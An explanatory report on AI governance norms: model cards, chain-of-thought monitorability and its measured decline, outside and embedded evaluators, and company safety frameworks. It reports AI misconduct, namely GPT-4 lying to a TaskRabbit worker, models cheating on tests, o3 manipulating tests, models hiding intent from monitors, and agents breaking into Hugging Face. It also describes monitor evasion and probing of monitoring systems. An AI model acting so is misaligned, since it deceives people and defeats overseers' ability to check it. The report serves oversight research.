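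Withholding weights is now common among American frontier developers, but safety is only part of the reason. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers instead of releasing the weights. When it declined to reveal GPT-4's size and training methods in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety. Outsiders can easily verify that a company has withheld a model, but not why. There is therefore little evidence of whether safety concerns alone would keep weights private if the commercial reason went away.

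There is some evidence that the norm of restraint in publishing could at least delay a release. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the models the following month. Other companies, including China's DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of their flagship models as a matter of strategy. Staged release has lasted better than secrecy, in that developers often let selected testers use a model before everyone else.

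### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Researchers could decide what their own conferences accepted, even if they could not stop a company from releasing a model. In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the likely harms of their work as well as the benefits. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, adopted a version of this for 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and consequences for society.

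Researchers did have a penalty here, because NeurIPS can reject a paper, and acceptance at a leading conference matters to a career. Clark's professors drew much of their influence from a similar hold over careers. In 2020 the conference received more than 9,000 submissions, sent a small number to a separate ethics review, and rejected four on ethical grounds.

Nearly everyone complied, because the statement needed only a paragraph, and a theoretical paper could simply say that the question did not apply. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One of its many questions is whether the authors have discussed possible negative effects, and they may answer no and explain why. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a rival meeting, later introduced its own impact statement, with a template that includes a stock sentence for authors who see nothing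 in particular to discuss.

The requirement became much lighter within a year, although no company had lobbied against it and no rival conference had gained from dropping it. Authors and reviewers had little use for most of the statements. Readers can check that a paper includes a statement, but not whether writing it changed anyone's research. Conferences also can't reject frontier AI companies' main models, because the companies launch them through their own websites instead of submitting them to a conference.

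### The case for readable reasoning

The newest of these norms, readable reasoning, depends on how models happen to work. Since late 2024, leading developers have trained models to work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person, or more often another AI model, can read this text for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word "monitorability" for how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

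Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models' readable reasoning was an unusual opportunity for safety that might not last. The 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute, universities and non-profits.

The argument for readable reasoning starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as text and then reads it. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any calculation with enough consecutive steps has to pass through it. If serious harm takes long planning, some of that planning should appear in the text.

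A model does not need to write out its reasoning on easier tasks, but it often does. Researchers had already found phrases such as "Let's hack" in models' reasoning and so caught them cheating on tests. Korbak and colleagues trusted this habit less than models' need for working memory on harder tasks, because training could remove the habit.

Even when a model needs written reasoning as working memory, people who read that reasoning may miss signs of misbehavior. The text has to contain some of the reasoning, but the incriminating part might not be in it, and a model could come to use words in ways that people can't decode. Some dangerous actions may also take little reasoning, particularly once people trust AI systems with important tasks.

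Korbak and colleagues listed several ways in which developers could lose the opportunity without meaning to:

- Training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from normal English.
- Training that rewards nice-looking reasoning may teach a model to write nice-looking reasoning, whatever it is actually doing.
- Training the final answers to please people can influence the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
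- A new design might let models reason at length internally, without text.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" asks developers to create good measures of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might go back to an earlier version if the reasoning became less readable during training. But the paper does not ask developers to promise to keep reasoning readable. It argues that a firm commitment could rule out better safety methods, and that a small loss of readability might be worth accepting for a much better-behaved model.

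OpenAI had followed part of the norm before the paper appeared. When it launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had not trained the chain of thought to comply with its policies, so that the text would remain useful for monitoring. It also hid the raw text from users, partly for competitive reasons. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model when its chain of thought showed an intent to misbehave could teach it to hide that intent while still misbehaving.

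Researchers at other developers had good reason to agree. Models were already writing out their reasoning because it improved their answers, and developers could use the text to find faults in their own tests and products. In 2025, developers could therefore follow the norm and protect this readable reasoning while giving up almost nothing.

### What developers reported

The request to measure and publish had an effect. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed two measures, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. The paper makes clear that neither measure can show that the text reflects what went on inside the model.

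A year later, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed. It breaks monitorability into five conditions, each of little use if an earlier one fails. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for hard tasks, people must be able to read it, and it must match the model's actual computation. A monitor reading it must catch harmful behaviour, and catch more than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

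Davies and Bearman rated all three companies' disclosures as full on the last condition and partial on the other four. OpenAI was the first to report, as part of an ordinary model release, how much it helps a monitor to read the model's reasoning. But the companies define and test the conditions differently, so readers can't use the results to rank them.

Outsiders also can't easily repeat the tests, because developers restrict access to the raw reasoning. They have some good reasons, since rivals could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. In an early 2026 pilot study, several developers gave METR, the non-profit evaluator, access to raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have such access routinely, along with details of each model's design.

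The strongest evidence that companies took the reporting seriously is that they published unfavorable findings about their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

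OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway. The disclosure brought press coverage and questions from US senator Chris Van Hollen, and Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Press reports, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed, suggested that the model had a "looped" design, which repeats some of its internal processing and so can do more reasoning without text. If the reports are right, OpenAI made the kind of design choice that Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh carefully. Their recommendations allow a developer to go ahead after doing so, and OpenAI may have done that.

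### Evidence of decline

The British institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how overseeing AI systems was likely to change. In December the institute followed up with measurements from its tests of models before release. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) summarises the results.

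One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The institute also found that recent models could evade monitoring more often than earlier ones when told to try.

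The result on mathematics weakens the premise of Korbak and colleagues' original argument, that a model must write down its reasoning on any task that is hard enough. That may still be true, but a task now has to be harder before the model needs to write its reasoning down, and more of what people would like to monitor falls below that level of difficulty.

Developers might be able to stop the decline if it came only from careless training, but models may also get better at reasoning without writing it out because they get better in general. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent advances in this ability already cast doubt on the future of monitoring. If general improvement is the cause, a developer could avoid every practice on Korbak and colleagues' list and still lose monitorability.

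More hopefully, the same paper reports that monitorability improved when models were trained specifically for it, including models where it had already declined. The paper links the gains to reasoning that reflects the model's behaviour more faithfully. It does not settle whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion. Any method that trains the reasoning directly must also address the old worry that the text will only look more informative.

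As it stands, the norm has failed its first serious test of durability, because following it began to require sacrifices. Companies still report monitorability but have not let a bad result stop a release. The norm is also hard to verify. "Consider monitorability" is too vague a promise to break, and although companies can easily record the reasoning, most outsiders can't see it. Readable reasoning is also useless unless someone reads it. OpenAI said that its monitoring would probably have caught its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the monitoring was not running at the time.

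No one can currently punish a developer for letting its models' reasoning become unreadable, and some researchers want firmer rules. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, that developers report the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps and have outsiders verify the figure. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, both among Korbak's co-authors, have argued for preserving transparent designs through company commitments or possibly regulation. If governments did regulate, researchers would still write the standard, as American academics do in accreditation, and the state would punish developers who broke it.

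### Why documentation spread furthest

Much of the difference in how well these norms have held comes from what they require developers to do or give up. A card for a small model takes less than an hour. A long system card takes far more work, but much of that work is testing that a careful developer would want to do anyway. More importantly, a developer can publish a card and still release the model. Holding back GPT-2 meant delaying its release, and preserving readable reasoning may now mean giving up a better design. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it followed the disclosure norm but reported that another norm was in trouble.

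Model cards probably lasted because people use them. Being easy to write can't alone explain it, because the NeurIPS impact statement took even less work and shrank to a line on a checklist. A programmer choosing a model on Hugging Face wants to know what it does, a business customer needs something to show its risk managers, and researchers and journalists go through a new system card within hours of its release. An impact statement in a theoretical paper had no comparable readers.

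Reputation seems to set a minimum for disclosure, which helps explain why big companies publish something and avoid the bottom of the Transparency Index, but so few try for the top. It works best on omissions that are easy to see. Journalists report on a missing system card, but rarely on a missing paragraph about the overlap between training data and test questions.

Law came too late to explain why model cards first spread. Google was publishing them in 2019 and OpenAI issued the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, before any of the current duties on frontier developers applied. Companies may have hoped that voluntary reports would prevent stricter rules, but this is difficult to prove or rule out. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some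 practices legally required.

The law could matter more in sustaining the norm, particularly for the disclosures that companies have been dropping. Wan and colleagues found that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The Index's latest scores date from late 2025, only months after the European duties began and before California's took effect, so they can't show whether legal duties have reversed the decline.

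## Testing for dangerous capabilities by outside evaluators

A developer that writes its own system card is assessing its own model. Outside scrutiny of frontier models began with tests of whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers devised these tests, and developers and governments later adopted them. In 2026 some evaluators also started working inside the companies. These evaluators can now see far more, but the companies still choose them and limit the evidence they may publish.

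### How a test works

An evaluator begins with a threat, a specific way a model could cause serious harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave access to ARC Evals, which later became METR. ARC Evals chose the threat of a model that copies itself to other computers, earns money to keep running and evades shutdown.

Nobody could safely test all of that at once, so the evaluators built smaller tasks that such a model would have to complete along the way. These included setting up a language model on a new server, writing a phishing message to a specific person and hiring a human online.

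Next, the evaluators had to draw out what the model could do, a process they call elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a program that ran the code it wrote and let it delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 needed a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A researcher operated the site, following the model's instructions. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

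The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. ARC Evals did not need a precise one, because GPT-4 was still ineffective at replicating itself. As models improved, METR developed a scale called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* = ½. If *k* were 1, the model would complete a fifth of the tasks that take a person 4*h*.

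The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest time horizon at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Someone still has to decide what time horizon is too long, and companies usually do so in their safety frameworks. As models improve, the scale also takes more work to maintain, because calibrating a task that takes a specialist a week requires a week of a specialist's time.

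A model that passes a capability test has the ability, but one that fails might still pass if evaluators used better tools or put in more effort. METR, an outside evaluator, said it expected that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could do better with more work to elicit their abilities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had less time to test them than it had for o1, an earlier model. It also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

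A model might also fail a test on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI read the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, and it also caught many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, so even this outside test relied partly on what the company told the testers.

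### How outside testing became routine

ARC Evals was a project of the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation run by Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who like Christiano had worked at OpenAI, founded the evaluation team in 2022. The team became a separate non-profit in December 2023 and took the name METR. Its authority was at first almost purely professional, since its few researchers knew how to measure something a developer wanted to know but could not make the developer act on the results.

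OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes as testers of o3 in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo specialises in studying scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and its *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6.

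Developers first let outside evaluators in without being legally required to. They learned something useful about their own products from the tests and got material for the system card. The tests also cost them little, as METR accepts no payment from AI companies. From the summer of 2023, officials also asked for outside testing, so it is hard to say how far the practice would have spread without their requests.

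Outside evaluators have been testing models before release for more than three years, but the time and information they get have depended on the company's launch schedule and goodwill. When METR complained about o3, OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

### What governments added

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities by then, so neither government invented this kind of testing. The British institute hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to run its tests.

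Governments paid for work on a scale that researchers could not have managed alone. The British institute built Inspect, free software for writing and running tests, which other evaluators and companies now use. Governments also have classified information that private evaluators lack. A realistic test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon requires such information, and Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a test of this kind.

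Some of the public money goes to independent researchers. METR lists the British institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

The British and American AI safety institutes both started with no legal power to require companies to give them access to models. Press reports in the spring of 2024 suggested that most developers had been slow to give the British institute unreleased models, months after promising to cooperate. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release, and the two institutes tested some models together later that year.

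The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint experts to do so, and to fine a developer that refuses access.

An institute that relies on agreements also needs politicians to keep it going. The American institute survived the change of president in 2025, but it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now places less emphasis on safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that the center was about to get a new director.

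### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Outside testers mostly used to get access to a model shortly before launch, through the same kind of interface as customers. METR argued in January 2025 that this was too late, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might sabotage its successor long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

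Apollo's example was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR also investigated. The problem arose so early in development that no test of the final model could have caught it.

METR had already been moving from testing models to examining companies. In October 2025 it published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, after reading both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asking for more evidence. METR (2025) then planned regular assessments of each company as a whole, which it would combine into an overview of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that no further redactions were important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

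Reading a company's reasoning can expose errors that a test of the model would miss. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to be much evidence about the overall risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It judged that Anthropic's report had not established the conclusion.

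METR staff have tested companies' defences too. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and other companies' leaders publicly supported the idea.

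AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations thought would make outside evaluations credible. The signatories asked for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. Companies could redact only to protect critical interests such as security, intellectual property and privacy, and only for a limited time. The signatories also wanted evaluators to have a direct line to the board and funding that an unflattering report would not end. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Joy Buolamwini, whose work on face recognition preceded model cards.

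*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI published its own principles at about the same time. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. Computer security researchers accept a similar delay, because a public description of an unfixed flaw can help attackers.

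### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic moved first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

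These terms differed significantly from earlier ones. Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under an older agreement. That agreement let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR already worked with OpenAI. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally.

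| Agreement | What the evaluators can use | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information; what employees say in discussions needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
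| OpenAI and METR | Intermediate versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information or ask for a delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

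Anthropic and OpenAI both give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI's restrictions also cover confidential information, but the company cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable.

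The evaluators have been frank about the limits on their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve each staff member Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to its agreement.

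The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the most damaging restriction. Evaluators wanted to work inside companies largely because of risks that arise before release. Transluce can study at least one internal model, but the public will learn only about models OpenAI has already released.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them and it had picked credible partners. Mowshowitz had doubts about Goodfire, whose role looked more like contract work than assessment. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027, so it may be too soon to call the gap a broken promise.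 Still, the commitment shrank within about two months of Altman making it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most revealing result of this closer access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, the people overseeing them have less time to notice a problem.

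Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

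That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

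Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it would have led readers to think the number was much lower.

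METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a case no outsider could have made from the public report alone.

However, Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to rivals and might worsen the risk that METR was studying. But a company would also give this reason to protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

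METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing. Earlier redactions had mattered much less. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed what OpenAI had removed, including details of the assurance checklist and longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said the removals had not affected the conclusions.

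METR's access let a competent outsider see many of the records of Anthropic's conduct, but METR could not publish everything they showed without Anthropic's consent. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the acceleration much as it previously had to trust Anthropic's, although METR has far less to gain from a reassuring answer.

### Who controls the evaluators

How far that trust is justified depends partly on how the evaluators are funded. METR is funded by donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses the companies' models for free, which would otherwise be expensive. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. These arrangements create less of a conflict of interest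 than ordinary financial auditing, in which companies pay the firms that check their accounts.

Social ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. Other objections are political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The field is small, so the people best able to find a hidden problem in a model have often worked with the people who built it.

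Gyges's more damaging point is that METR lacks the power of a bank supervisor. Supervisors have legal authority, so a bank cannot turn them away for asking awkward questions, but Anthropic chose METR and can withdraw its access. Even if Anthropic never threatens to do so, an evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to phrase its criticism carefully. METR's recent reports suggest that this has not silenced it, since they include findings that embarrassed the company, but it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use.

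There are also too few evaluators. *The situation we are in* quotes a METR staff member who calls the organisation "woefully under-resourced" for everything companies and governments ask of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes going further than the current pilots by having third parties rigorously check companies' systems, practices and safety claims against relevant standards. METR could not do that for the whole industry when a question about one company takes it eleven weeks.

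None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. So far, company policies have given outside results little formal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy half marks for outside replication of its tests, because the company promised to publish key materials but did not require anyone to repeat the tests.

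Transluce is perhaps the evaluator best placed to influence a company's decisions. OpenAI will give Transluce's complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which the company has said can delay a launch, and Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. A state could go further by making outside review compulsory, as Illinois will with annual audits from 2028. Until a law protects their access, evaluators depend on companies continuing to think that outside testing is worth the embarrassment its findings may cause.

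## Company safety frameworks and how they have been revised

An outside test achieves little unless the developer has decided in advance what it must do if the result is bad, and developers make that decision in their safety frameworks. Researchers proposed these frameworks, Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, and most other companies followed when governments set a deadline. Twelve developers have now published a framework, but many have since loosened their commitments, including Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

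### How the promises work

The central promise in a framework has an if-then form. In Anthropic's early policy, the promise about chemical and biological weapons had four parts:

1. **Capability threshold.** A model could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise to make such a weapon.
2. **Test.** Anthropic checks whether a new model has reached the threshold.
3. **Required safeguard.** If it has, Anthropic adds stricter protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights.
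4. **Consequence.** If the protections are not ready, Anthropic holds the model back or stops training.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined on purpose, because nobody could yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

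People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise like this, because it takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold. That also makes a framework easy to adopt, so signing early is weak evidence that a company will accept the consequence later.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When its models had clearly approached a threshold but the company was not sure they had passed it, it added the safeguards as a precaution. To meet the standard, it built better filters for weapons-related content at a cost it judged reasonable. The if-then promise therefore worked at least once, in a case where the company could afford the safeguard.

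### From ARC Evals to Seoul

ARC Evals, the evaluation team that became METR, described responsible scaling policies in September 2023. According to *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, such a policy should specify what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR also asked how outsiders could verify that a developer was keeping its commitments, and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes to them.

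Researchers at ARC Evals formulated the norm of responsible scaling, and Anthropic was the first developer to practise it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September, a week before the date on ARC Evals' page. However, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own, and a company has little reason to give away credit it deserves.

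OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required either. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

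This market force depends on how scarce researchers are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also does not identify the practices, so his account can't show that recruits carried safety frameworks from one company to another. Meanwhile, the British government was promoting the same idea as "responsible capability scaling". Rivalry, shared professional opinion and official encouragement could each explain OpenAI's decision.

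The evidence is clearer for the companies that came later. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the terms listed in Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would publish a framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below it. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies had until the next summit, in France, to publish their frameworks.

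That summit opened on 10 February 2025. The publication dates that Zhu collected show that the deadline worked well. Seven of the twelve developers with a published framework released their first between 3 and 17 February 2025: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia. Rivalry alone is unlikely to have led seven companies to publish within the same two weeks. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, so officials may have influenced its timing too.

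The governments had no penalty for companies that missed the deadline. Six of the sixteen organizations listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) have no published framework in Zhu's collection: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. xAI met the deadline with a draft and did not replace it until August. Researchers had supplied the content of the norm and governments had made it common, but for most of this period a company that ignored it risked only embarrassment. Laws in a few places have since made frameworks compulsory for some developers.

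### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

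Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, at 20 per cent against 75. Because a competitor has already promised these practices, a developer can't easily call them unrealistic.

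Many promises were too vague for anyone to verify whether companies had kept them. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero.

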